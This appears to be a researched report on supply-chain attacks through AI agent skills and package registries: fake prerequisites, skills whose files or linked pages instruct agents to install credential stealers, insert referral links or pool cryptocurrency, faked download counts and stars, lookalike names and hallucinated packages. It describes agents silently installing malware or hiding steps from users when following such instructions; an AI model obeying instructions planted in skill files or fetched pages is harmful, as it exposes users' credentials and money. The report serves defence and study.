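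Someone installing a skill is setting up a tool that runs commands, so an instruction to run another command seems normal. The same instruction on a ClickFix page needs an explanation, because opening a terminal for a website is strange enough to make a careful person stop.

Technical experience may make the trick more effective. Antiy points out that someone with few computer skills may not manage to open a command window, which an engineer can do easily. Engineers are also wary of email attachments but less so of anything that looks like a developer tool. Antiy compares the campaign to XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which developers used unofficial copies of Apple's app-building software that contained malicious code. Antiy gives no figures on how often engineers fall for ClickFix, so the effect of experience is plausible but not measured.

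In the usual attack through npm or PyPI, a package's installation script needs no help from the user, but a scanner can find the harmful code in it. A fake prerequisite keeps the malware outside the skill, and when VirusTotal examined a "Yahoo Finance" skill from hightower6eu, none of its antivirus engines flagged the file. The drawback for the attacker is an extra step at which the victim can refuse.

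### Promises of speed and borrowed names

A user called zaycv published the imitation tool that Snyk reported, naming it "clawhub" as if it were the registry's official command-line program. Its description advertised "advanced caching and compression" and better performance when publishing skills. Snyk thinks this was aimed at experienced users who are frustrated with slow tools and would install an "optimization" without questioning its prerequisites.

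The promise is also hard to check. Users can tell immediately whether a skill has summarized a video, but they don't see caching happen, so they might not suspect a tool that does nothing. ClawHub removed the skill on February 3. The attacker uploaded a renamed version later that day, and it had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning.

Malicious packages in npm and PyPI often depend on someone mistyping a name. The ClawHub imitation could benefit from typos too, but its description also gave people a reason to choose it. A skill called omnicogg similarly appealed to convenience, offering a single interface to Reddit, Steam, Spotify, GitHub, Discord and YouTube. Cohen (2026), in *Anatomy of a Deception*, notes that it asked for access keys to all of these services, which such a tool would plausibly need. The skill contained no code that could provide the interface.

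Other attackers used the names of well-known brands. Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) describes a skill called google-qx4 that posed as an integration for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Its fake prerequisite was again called openclaw-core. No such program exists, but the name sounds like part of OpenClaw, so the skill exploited users' trust in both Google and the agent's makers. The Windows download was on GitHub, which developers use every day and network filters usually allow. In some of the January skills, the Mac command displayed an Apple web address that it never contacted.

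A careful visitor can often spot a phishing page imitating a bank or email provider from its web address. That check is less useful on a registry, where every listing has the registry's address regardless of who wrote it. The publisher's name is a better clue, but outside developers write many legitimate skills for Google products, so a user may not find it odd that one doesn't come from Google.

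### Victims with something to steal

Nearly half of the skills Koi categorized concerned cryptocurrency or Polymarket. Someone who installs a wallet tracker probably has a wallet, and a thief who obtains its private key can move the money without going through a bank. A trading tool also has an obvious reason to ask for an exchange password or key, so the request raises less suspicion.

Antiy links the other themes to other kinds of victims. Office integrations could expose company documents and email, social media tools could expose the accounts of people who publish for a living, and system utilities might attract administrators with extensive access. Not all the themes were this selective, and Koi says attackers chose YouTube skills for their mass appeal.

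The attackers may also have chosen Macs deliberately. The Hacker News connects this to reports that people were buying Mac Minis to run OpenClaw around the clock. A computer that an agent uses all day is likely to hold logins for its owner's email, calendar and messaging accounts.

The malicious skills targeted victims more precisely than Atomic Stealer's earlier lures. Pirated software attracts anyone who wants a program for free, and a malicious code package reaches any developer who needs it. A skill's description lets the attacker select people by what they own. The skill also reaches people who have already decided to give an agent broad access to their computer.

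### Harmless uploads that build a reputation

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill before a malicious one. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes a publisher called 26medias with at least two skills on ClawHub. 26medias presented runware as an image generator and bob-p2p-beta as a marketplace for online services. But bob-p2p-beta instructed the agent to store the private key to the user's cryptocurrency wallet unencrypted, buy a worthless token called $BOB and send payments through servers that the attacker controlled.

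The publisher also posed as an agent named BobVonNeumann on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and recommended its skills to other agents there. Regalado told SC Media that anyone could repeat the method by creating a convincing persona, gaining trust with a harmless skill, and then releasing a harmful one.

The evidence that runware served this purpose is limited. Somalkar and Regalado, of the security firm Straiker, write only that it "may" have been there to establish trust, and they list runware itself as potentially malicious. The scheme also looks small, since the token's total market value was about $2,400. In the ClawHavoc campaign, OpenSourceMalware marked three early skills from malicious publishers as not malicious. These could have been attempts to build a reputation, but could equally have been unfinished attacks.

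In package registries and browser extension stores, an attacker may release a working product, wait for people to depend on it and then send out a malicious update. With skills, the attacker may not need an update. Snyk points out that when a setup step refers to a text-sharing page, the attacker can change the command on that page without changing the skill. Comparing the skill's files with a previously reviewed copy will then show no difference.

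### Requests to the person and requests to the agent

A SKILL.md file can contain instructions for the person, the agent or both. In the simplest ClawHavoc attack, a person reads the setup section, copies the command and runs it. The agent plays no part, so limits on what it can do, such as a sandbox, don't apply to the command. Snyk gives this as a reason for attackers to involve the user.

Many people install skills without opening the files. Trend Micro studied 39 skills, largely overlapping with Koi's list, that could trick these people through their agents. Each skill required a program called OpenClawCLI and linked to a website with installation instructions, which the agent would read and decide whether to follow. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, OpenClaw recognized the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, a much older model, it either installed the program silently or kept asking the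 user to install it.

The malware then opened a fake system window asking for the user's password and requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission. It doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so its results show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

When the agent passes on the request, the user may never see the attacker's text. In a conversation invented by Snyk, a user asks the agent to check Gmail, and the agent offers to install a Google skill. It then says the skill needs openclaw-core and provides the link. By this point the user is in the middle of a task, and the request comes from the assistant they chose to help with it. Meller argues that even an agent that cannot run commands is dangerous, because it can confidently describe a malicious step as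 the standard way to install something.

It is reasonable to worry that people are more likely to obey an agent than a document, but none of these reports tested this. Unlike a setup page, an agent running a capable model can also protect the user by refusing to pass on the request, as Opus 4.5 did.

Some skills need nothing more from the person once they are installed. One example is ClawSwarm, which connects an agent to an outside network that coordinates the work of many agents. The registry's own audit, ClawHub's *ClawSwarm*, warns that the skill has the agent check in every 30 minutes and follow remote instructions that can change at any time. The skill also stores and sends identifying registration data. The audit advises users to require their own approval before the agent posts messages, accepts tasks or does anything involving money or outside accounts.

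ClawSwarm is less clearly deceptive than the ClawHavoc skills, because the audit describes it as connecting to the network openly. A user could still agree to join the network without realizing that the agent will keep following instructions from it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes the related danger of skills that quietly change what an agent will do the next time it starts. The attacker only has to persuade the user to install such a skill.

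### What continued after screening began

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the registry had introduced VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that users could still download.

| Skill | What it offered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | Help with TradingView, a site for market charts | Installed password-stealing malware through a fake prerequisite |
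| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | The same | The same |
| omnicogg | One interface to several online services | Led to Atomic Stealer through a disguised installation command |
| money-radar | Advice on banks, brokers and money transfers | Put the publisher's referral links in its recommendations |
| letssendit | Joint launch of a cryptocurrency token | Collected money from agents so that the operator could buy first |

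The two TradingView skills appeared on May 17, more than three months after Koi's report. They used the same sequence of steps as ClawHavoc, with new malware and a new server. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the skills and had no verdict on the other. VirusTotal's AI analysis had identified the same pattern in the "Yahoo Finance" skill in February, so the audit failed in May on a kind of lure that was already known.

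The omnicogg skill had been public knowledge for even longer. Cohen, of the security firm JFrog, described it on March 6, when it was 19 days old and had more than 5,000 downloads. The attacker had padded one file to an abnormal size, and many scanners skip very large files. ClawHub's scanner did give the skill a medium-risk warning, which Cohen attributes to the access it requested rather than to the malware. Unit 42 found the skill still available in mid-May.

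The other two skills needed no malware. The publisher of money-radar aimed it at people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore comparing financial services. Before answering any question, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and the skill instructed it to always use the referral links provided. The publisher could control the recommendations after installation by changing the list. Programs have long replaced the links that web users click with ones that earn someone a commission. Here, the agent made the recommendation itself, and the user had little reason to suspect that it was an advertisement.

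The letssendit skill instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at its lowest price before distributing any to the agents. When the token went on public sale, outside buyers might mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell at a profit. Unit 42 compares this to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters drive up the price of something they own and then sell it. It does not report how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost.

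Five skills are too few to show how common such attacks were, and Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined to find them. Its parent company sells protection against this threat. The cases show that a fake prerequisite could still pass ClawHub's checks in May, and that some publishers had found ways to profit without one. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the publishers. In June, OpenClaw began attaching a card to each skill to document what the skill does and where it came from, and added an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions.

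## Are stars, downloads and a well-known repository good evidence of safety?

Someone looking for a calendar skill on a registry will find many advertised for the same purpose. Most people can't judge them by reading the files, so they look at how many others have chosen each one. ClawHub displays a skill's downloads, and the registry skills.sh displays installs and the stars on the GitHub repository that holds the skill. A star is a GitHub user's public bookmark, and developers often take many stars as a sign of approval.

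Popularity can be some evidence of safety, because a useless tool should lose its users, and if a popular one stole passwords, somebody might notice and warn the rest. This reasoning assumes that the stars and downloads come from real people, and that the skill those people tried is the same one on offer today. Researchers tested both assumptions in 2026, and an attacker exploited the second in a real campaign.

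### False downloads

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill named "What Would Elon Do?" on ClawdHub (now ClawHub). According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, its stated purpose was to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. When they used it, it displayed a message announcing a harmless hack. O'Reilly had put the instruction that caused this in a second file rather than in SKILL.md. *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, a case study of the test, notes that ClawdHub did not display all of a skill's files, which made skills hard to review before downloading.

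O'Reilly told The Stack that the site neither limited download requests nor checked for repeat requests from the same person. A simple script raised the count above 4,000 and took the skill to the top of the chart. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run it.

O'Reilly's explanation is that users mistake popularity for safety. The test fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the false downloads both made the skill look trusted and moved it to where people would see it first. Some of the 16 may have ignored the download count, and the test didn't include an identical skill with an honest count for comparison.

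The security firm Silverfort ran a larger test in March, which it describes in *Hijacking trust*. By then ClawHub's normal download route had the checks that O'Reilly had found missing. It limited requests and counted repeated downloads by the same user only once an hour. But the programmers had accidentally left the function that raises the download count open to the public, with no checks.

Silverfort's test skill connected an agent to Outlook email and calendars. One of its scripts also sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name, labelled as usage statistics. The researchers faked more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. They recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities over the next six days, some of them at public companies.

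The number of executions can exceed the number of users, since someone who used the skill every morning would be counted several times. The reports included usernames, so Silverfort could presumably have counted the users, but it published only the number of executions. Like O'Reilly, it had no other skill to compare the result with. Still, the result shows that a stranger could get code onto many machines with a few minutes of work.

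The false count also misled an agent. When Silverfort asked OpenClaw to find a skill for managing email and appointments, OpenClaw picked the test skill and gave its high score as the reason. ClawHub based that score on both the skill's downloads and how well its text matched the request. This was a single example, but it shows that a faked download count can affect an agent's choice even if no person sees it. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

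The problem also existed outside ClawHub. Orca Security studied another prominent skill marketplace, which it does not name, and found that anyone could raise a skill's install count by sending web requests. Orca raised a test skill's count to several thousand, and the skill appeared on the home page, where real users found it. The company published a log of affected machines but no total.

Download counts on package registries have been easy to inflate for years. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes raising a test package on npm to 17,000 downloads in about an hour with an office laptop. An attacker can also raise the count just by publishing new versions, because security scanners and mirror sites automatically download each one, adding 100 to 150 downloads every time. The attackers behind the ambar-src package published 428 harmless versions in two hours. When they added malicious code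 three days later, the package already had more than 30,000 downloads, many of them from automated systems, including malware scanners.

### AIR's borrowed stars

An attacker can also avoid faking popularity by placing a skill in a repository that already has a reputation. The security firm AIR did this with a skill called brand-landingpage in an experiment it published on June 22, 2026. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

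The Hacker News reports that the skill offered to interview users about their brand and then build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. AIR opened a pull request to add it to a collection of 156 skills whose repository had about 36,000 stars. A maintainer accepted the change within days, and the skill's listing then showed the whole repository's star count. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

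The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address that AIR owned. At first the address led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts.

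The stars may all have been genuine, but GitHub users gave them to a collection of skills, and nearly all of the stars came before brand-landingpage was added. O'Reilly had told 404 Media that supply-chain attackers are "hijacking trust they've already placed in someone else", and gave the example of breaking into a respected developer's account. AIR got the same benefit by having one contribution accepted.

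### Why reading the file did not settle the matter

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the file in the public repository. The opening phase instructs the agent to consult Stitch's documentation, treat it as the "ground truth", and check that the software is installed and up to date. If the software is missing, the agent is to install it, by default for the whole machine. The agent is also told to spare the user the technical details and never display the access key.

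Each of these instructions is good practice for a new tool. A model's training data may predate the product, so the author sends the model to the current documentation. Most users don't want to hear about installation problems, and keeping keys off the screen protects them. But together they let whoever controls the documentation page decide what the agent installs, and the user hears little about it. Hoppe points out that an honest author would have had no reason to change any of the instructions.

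Only the address was wrong. It contained the product's name but did not belong to Google, and it came at the end of the file, far from the instructions that depended on it. A reviewer who knew where Google hosts Stitch, or who looked up the address's owner, could have become suspicious, but one who only opened the link during the review would have been reassured because the page was Google's.

An automated audit made a similar mistake. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated April 23, rates an early copy of the skill as safe. It notes that the skill has the agent download outside software, but describes AIR's address as the vendor's own and the step as standard setup. The skill also passed all 16 validation checks in a review by Tessl, another registry, but those checks cover the file's structure and formatting, which can be correct even in a malicious skill.

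Even a reviewer who made no mistakes could not have guaranteed what the page would later contain. Snyk had pointed out the same weakness in setup steps hosted on text-sharing pages, and keeping an exact copy of the reviewed skill would not have protected a user from it. The Hacker News adds that Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch content from outside addresses.

The link can also go bad without any dishonesty by the skill's author, because an address that was correct on the day of the review can later belong to somebody else. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* describes a later AIR study of 925 skills that relied on dead links. AIR registered the abandoned addresses, so it could supply whatever content the skills fetched from them. Sequoia, which has invested in AIR, writes that the company "took control" of about 134,000 agents. That figure refers to agents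 that had installed the skills, and many of those agents may never have followed the dead link.

A skill can also change simply because its author edits the files. Orca published a harmless skill, waited for the marketplace to scan it and then added malicious instructions. The marketplace kept showing the clean result next to the altered skill. It scanned skills when they first appeared and again when they passed a certain level of popularity, so an attacker who inflates the install count risks triggering the second scan. The marketplace eventually flagged Orca's skill, although Orca doesn't say what led to this, and real users had already installed it by then.

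### How much of AIR's account holds up

AIR published the experiment while launching its own marketplace of vetted skills, and used the article to promote that marketplace. The Hacker News warns that AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000, the corporate accounts and the claim that AIR could have taken full control of every agent.

The method is much better supported. Hoppe traced the pull request and its review on GitHub and read the file. It was still in the repository in late September, three months after AIR had revealed what it was. The April audit confirms at least one of the clean verdicts, and skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) displays the 37,600 borrowed stars beside the skill.

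That listing also shows 27,500 installs and gives May 2 as the date the skill was first seen. Other sites showed different counts at different times, from 20,200 in Claude Marketplaces' *brand-landingpage* to 30,624 in Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026). These numbers don't confirm AIR's claim, because they count installs, whereas AIR says it counted agents that had gone on to read the replaced page and run the script.

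If both figures are right, nearly every counted install led to an agent running AIR's script, which would be surprising because many people might install the skill and never try it. But Vibe Index lists several ways to install the skill, including copying the file by hand, and the skills.sh counter probably misses some of them. AIR's figure may also include agents that had the skill installed but never ran the script. The safest conclusion is that the skill spread to thousands of machines, and that nobody outside AIR knows how many ran the script.

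The experiment also can't show which signal persuaded people, because AIR combined the stars, the clean scans and the advertisement. Someone who arrived from Instagram may never have looked at the stars.

### The copied Paperclip skills

In July 2026, an attacker used a changing skill to commit real theft. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs is the research arm of a company that sells security for agents.

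On July 2, a GitHub user called karli-paperclip created an organization with a name similar to the real Paperclip project's and copied the project's entire repository, including its skills. By July 5, people were installing the copied skills through skills.sh. The skill files were still identical to the originals. On July 11, the attacker added a setup document in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and similar secrets and sent the results to the attacker's server.

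The main file of each skill still described a legitimate job. The malicious command was in the setup document, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a cautious user would not see the command in the file they read first. Some of the skills did not contain the command but referred the agent to another skill in the family, which led it to the document. The document described the attacker's version as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against using the genuine package.

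The skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list on the day they became malicious. Their install counters totaled more than 1.7 million by August 2, when GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them. Both companies acted within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

The 1.7 million figure greatly overstates the number of victims. Zenity Labs stresses that the counters do not measure unique users and that it doesn't know how many people the attack harmed. On July 11, the trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six together, so the six must have had almost equal counts. Later, individual skills repeatedly showed counts of nearly 300,000. That would happen if people usually installed all six at once and each installation was counted six times. The number of installations would then be closer to 300,000.

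Even that number may be too high. It includes repeated and automated installs, and Zenity Labs doesn't report checking for faked ones. The skills were week-old copies of another project's, so such fast growth is a reason to suspect that some installs were faked. People who installed the skills were also safe from the setup document if their agent never opened it.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* covers skills that were clean for about six days before the attacker made them malicious. Most of the installs came in the three weeks after that, so most people who installed the skills got a malicious version, and a review of the files at that point could have found the command. The article describes the attacker's trick as patience, with clean skills gathering installs before the switch. The timeline supports this only in part, though the early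 installs may have helped the skills onto the trending list.

Nobody stopped the skills for 22 days, even though the registry publicly showed them among its most popular. When the same attacker uploaded malicious Python packages to PyPI, Amazon's security service and an independent researcher reported one in under two hours, and the researcher caught a second within an hour. They were monitoring new uploads and did not depend on complaints from users. If having many users made a skill safer, the Paperclip copies should have been the first of the attacker's products to be caught.

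Zenity (2026) reports in a press release that another malicious skill went undetected for several months, during which it passed 250,000 installs and entered a major registry's top 150. The release does not name the skill, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

### The market in GitHub stars

Stars cost a little more to fake than downloads, because each has to come from a GitHub account. Merchants sell them openly. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found prices from $0.10 to $2 per star, often with a minimum order of 50 or 100 and delivery within days or hours. At the lowest price, it would cost about $3,600 to buy as many stars as AIR's host repository had.

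He and colleagues searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same repositories within the same short periods, as accounts run by a seller of stars would when filling orders. They found six million suspected fake stars. To avoid accusing projects that fake accounts had starred only as camouflage, they then identified 18,617 repositories where suspected fakes made up most of the new stars in at least one month and over a tenth of the total.

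Suspected fake-star campaigns peaked in July 2024, when they involved 16.66 percent of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. The researchers based their suspicions on statistics and had no access to evidence such as the accounts' IP addresses, but later deletions strongly support them. By January 2025, about 90 percent of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. Judging by their names, many of the deleted repositories had offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were spreading malware.

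One surviving repository followed the same course as the Paperclip copies, but more slowly. It looked like a machine-learning project and had 197 suspected fake stars. Six months after creating it, the owner added a link to malware.

Bought stars did not attract many real ones. A 1 percent increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07 percent increase in real stars the following month, compared with 0.36 percent for the same increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned negative. These are correlations, and people who buy stars may run worse projects. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending page, and those records covered five programming languages.

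These results look milder than those from ClawHub, where a few thousand false downloads brought real users within hours. The sites' ranking methods may explain some of the difference. He and colleagues think that GitHub's trending page filters out most artificial popularity. ClawHub ranked a skill higher in search results as its download count rose, so false downloads directly made it more visible. The GitHub study ends before skills existed, and nobody appears to have repeated it for repositories that contain them.

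### When the numbers still help

| Signal | What it measures | What faking or borrowing it took |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads or installs | Requests that a server received, including repeated and automated ones | A script and a few minutes, on sites with weak checks |
| Stars | Accounts that marked a repository, at any time and for any reason | $0.10 to $2 per star |
| A place in a well-known repository | That the repository accepted the skill once | One competent pull request |
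| A clean scan | That a scanner found nothing alarming in the files on a certain date | Keeping the harmful part on an outside page, or adding it later |

A signal is better evidence of safety if an attacker would find it hard to produce. The suspected fake accounts that He and colleagues studied mostly gave stars, and rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or joined discussions. Years of such activity by many different people are therefore better evidence about a project than its star count. But that history is evidence about the project as a whole, not about a skill added to it last week. A well-known repository is better evidence if its owner wrote the skill, or reviews every change to it, than if it collects contributions from strangers.

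Popularity can also help a user find the original project. The fake Paperclip repository was only three days old when its skills appeared on skills.sh. Anyone who compared it with the real project would have seen which came first, whatever the install counts were by then. This works only if the user thinks to look for a second version, and the attacker's instructions discouraged agents from looking by telling them to treat skills.sh as the "source of truth" and not to go to GitHub.

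O'Reilly told 404 Media that users should check who maintains a skill, when it last changed and which files it includes. Those checks might have exposed the Paperclip copies, which had a new owner and a recent change to their setup instructions. They would have done little to expose brand-landingpage, which had a respectable host and harmless files. To catch it, a user would have had to check who owned the address in its last few lines.

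## How do lookalike and invented names mislead people and agents?

The name is often the only part of a package or skill that a person types or an agent looks up. Attackers exploited this in package registries years before skills existed.

In late 2015 and early 2016, Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, ran an experiment on typosquatting, which means publishing something under a name that people easily mistake for a trusted one. He uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Algorithms generated 166 of the names by making small changes to real ones, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Each package sent details about the machine to a university server and warned the user about the probable mistake. The code ran at 17,289 internet addresses, at least 43.6 percent of them with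 administrator rights.

The most-installed package was urllib2, the correctly spelled name of a module built into Python at the time. Nobody needed to install that module, and nobody had registered its name on PyPI. The package reached 3,929 addresses in almost two weeks. Tschacher also collected past installation commands from 1,454 machines and found that people often asked for "git" and "scikit", which look more like shortened names than typos. Attackers can therefore exploit sensible guesses as well as typing errors.

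In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an attack can work even if the victim uses the right package name. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) describes how Birsan read a file from a public PayPal project and noticed that it listed packages that were not on npm because PayPal kept them in a private store. If someone published a public package with the same name as a private one, the installer often chose the public one. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that the attacker only had to give the public package a higher version number.

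This attack became known as dependency confusion. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* reports that systems at companies including Microsoft, Tesla and Uber automatically fetched Birsan's test packages. Birsan earned more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem, according to *10th February 2021*, an entry in Simon Willison's link blog. Within a week, imitators had published over 275 similar packages on npm, according to TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks*.

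### What edit distance can catch

A registry can search for lookalike names by calculating edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. The imitation of ClawHub's command-line tool first went by "clawhub" and later by "clawdhub1". Turning the first name into the second takes two insertions, a "d" and a "1", so the distance is two. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold for typosquatting filters at one or two edits, so a filter set to two would have flagged the new name.

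Most of the other imitations would have passed. Koi lists 28 names in this group:

| Type of name | Number | Edits from "clawhub" |
|---|---|---|
| The same name | 1 | 0 |
| One extra character, such as "clawwhub" | 4 | 1 |
| "clawhubcli" | 1 | 3 |
| A hyphen and five random characters at the end | 22 | 6 |

A threshold of two edits misses 23 of the 28. A threshold of six would catch them all but be useless in practice, because any two names of six letters or fewer are within six edits of each other. Even two edits can be too many in a crowded registry. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, compared 104 names invented by language models with the roughly five million names on PyPI and npm. Eighty-one of the invented names were within two edits of a real package's name, so Churilov lowered the limit to one.

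Edit distance also fails when an attacker spells a brand correctly and adds a word to it. Xygeni's *Malicious Code Digest 77* describes a malicious npm package called date-fns-lite, which adds five characters to the name of date-fns, a widely used date library. The ClawHavoc skills borrowed the names of Google Workspace, Yahoo Finance and the Phantom cryptocurrency wallet in the same way. If the brand's owner has never published a skill, the filter has no official name to compare with the fake one.

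A filter could also look for a protected name inside longer ones. Together with a one-edit threshold, this would have caught all 28 ClawHub imitations. The rule works well for "clawhub" because outsiders rarely have a good reason to use that name, but for "polymarket" it would flag every legitimate tool that outside developers wrote for the betting site. OpenSourceMalware lists spelling mistakes as another warning sign, and one of the first malicious skills was called polymarket-traiding-bot. That error may have been accidental, since few people would search for "traiding".

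Lookalike names also appear in the web addresses inside a file. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills that sent people to convincing imitation websites hosting malware. A brand name in an address proves little because anyone can register a domain that contains one, as AIR's imitation of Google's Stitch address showed. Some ClawHavoc commands displayed addresses without brand names, built from phrases such as "app-distribution" and "setup-service". These look official but don't resemble any particular name, so an edit-distance filter would not find them.

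### How registries allot names

PyPI and npm give an ordinary package name to the first person who registers it. npm also has scopes, which are prefixes under which only the owner can publish packages. Packagist, the registry for the PHP language, puts the publisher's name in front of every package name. Boggiano (2016), in *Typo Squatting and Packagist*, quotes Tschacher's thesis on why this is safer. If a user misspells the package name but not the publisher's, an attacker cannot have registered the misspelled name, because only the real publisher can create packages under that prefix.

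The main skill registries also identify a skill partly by its owner.

| Registry | How it identifies an entry | What a stranger can publish |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Package name | Any free name that PyPI has not prohibited |
| npm | Package name, with or without a scope | Any free name outside other people's scopes |
| Packagist | Publisher and package | Packages under the stranger's own publisher name |
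| ClawHub | Publisher and skill | Skills under a GitHub account at least a week old |
| skills.sh | GitHub owner, repository and skill | Skills in the stranger's own repository |
| SkillsMP | Listing drawn from a public GitHub repository | Skills in the stranger's own repository |

Users who know a skill's rightful owner can avoid lookalikes, but many know only what they want the skill to do. In the ClawHavoc campaign, the account jordanprater published "youtube-summarize", while hightower6eu published copies of a skill under that name with random endings added. Honest developers also copy each other's skills and end up sharing names, so a duplicate name alone doesn't indicate an attack.

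A company's name on a skill doesn't prove who wrote it either. ClawHub's *JFrog Skills PoC* audits a skill that silently installs an npm package whenever the user writes a message in capital letters. The package's scope ends in "jfrog", the name of a security firm. An employee may have written the skill as a demonstration ("PoC" usually stands for "proof of concept").

### Names that models invent

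The omnicogg skill, which led Mac users to password-stealing malware, also told them to install a Python package that did not exist. Cohen suggests that the attacker may have planned to register the name later, a form of dependency confusion. The package may also have been a decoy, meant only to get people to run the malicious installation command. Or a language model may have written the instructions and made up the package. Antiy suspects that attackers used AI to write the documentation of other ClawHavoc skills.

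Models often make up package names when they write code. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, register one and wait for someone to install it on the model's advice. This is called slopsquatting, a term that Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* credits to Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation. It can work even when the user makes no typing error and the attacker isn't imitating a real package.

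In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often AI models produce names of software packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked every package against the registries' lists. On average, 5.2 percent of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7 percent of those from open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names.

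Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of their package references were invented, about the same as for the better models of 2024. DeepSeek, the only one with openly available weights, had a rate of 4.8 percent. This was higher than the rates of the two Claude models but within the range of the commercial models, so the wide gap of 2024 between open and commercial models had closed. About 2 to 3 percent of the nearly 200,000 answers contained an invented package. The models had no tools for looking names up, and stronger models have appeared since, so current agents may do better. Smaller models can do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, averaged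 24.7 percent for Python.

Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. An earlier version of the paper reported 127, but 26 of those came from correct code. Python code sometimes loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it, and the earlier version counted these loading names as invented.

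Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, only 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the other names. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names encourages attackers. About 1 percent of the names were registered in both the published and unpublished groups. But the groups were small, and the main comparison could have detected an effect only if publication had raised the rate to about 10 percent.

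### How an invented name spread through skills

When a model writes a mistake into an instruction file, other people's agents can repeat it. Charlie Eriksen, of the security firm Aikido, found a case while searching GitHub for commands that mention unpublished packages. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces it to October 17, 2025, when someone added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository. At least two of them included a command to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist.

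The name appears to combine jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for updating code. It is six single-character edits away from jscodeshift and five from react-codemod, so a typosquatting filter would probably have missed it. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the skills before publishing them.

Other people then copied the repository, and by January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories, including about 100 forks that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Another person had switched the command to a different package runner but kept the invented name. None of the repositories was especially prominent.

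The skills used npx, a program that runs npm packages. If a package isn't on the machine, npx shows its name and a confirmation prompt before downloading it. Eriksen thinks agents and people both usually accept. The prompt also gives them little information for deciding. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes an earlier case in which a software project's own documentation told users to run a package that nobody had published. If an attacker had claimed the name, npx would have shown the same routine prompt.

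Eriksen registered react-codeshift on January 14, 2026, and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because mirror sites and security scanners fetch new packages. Downloads usually then fall to zero, but this package had another 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what made each request, so some could have come from people or other automated tools. No one was harmed. A real attack would probably have reached few machines at first, but agents following the skills would have kept installing the package on new ones.

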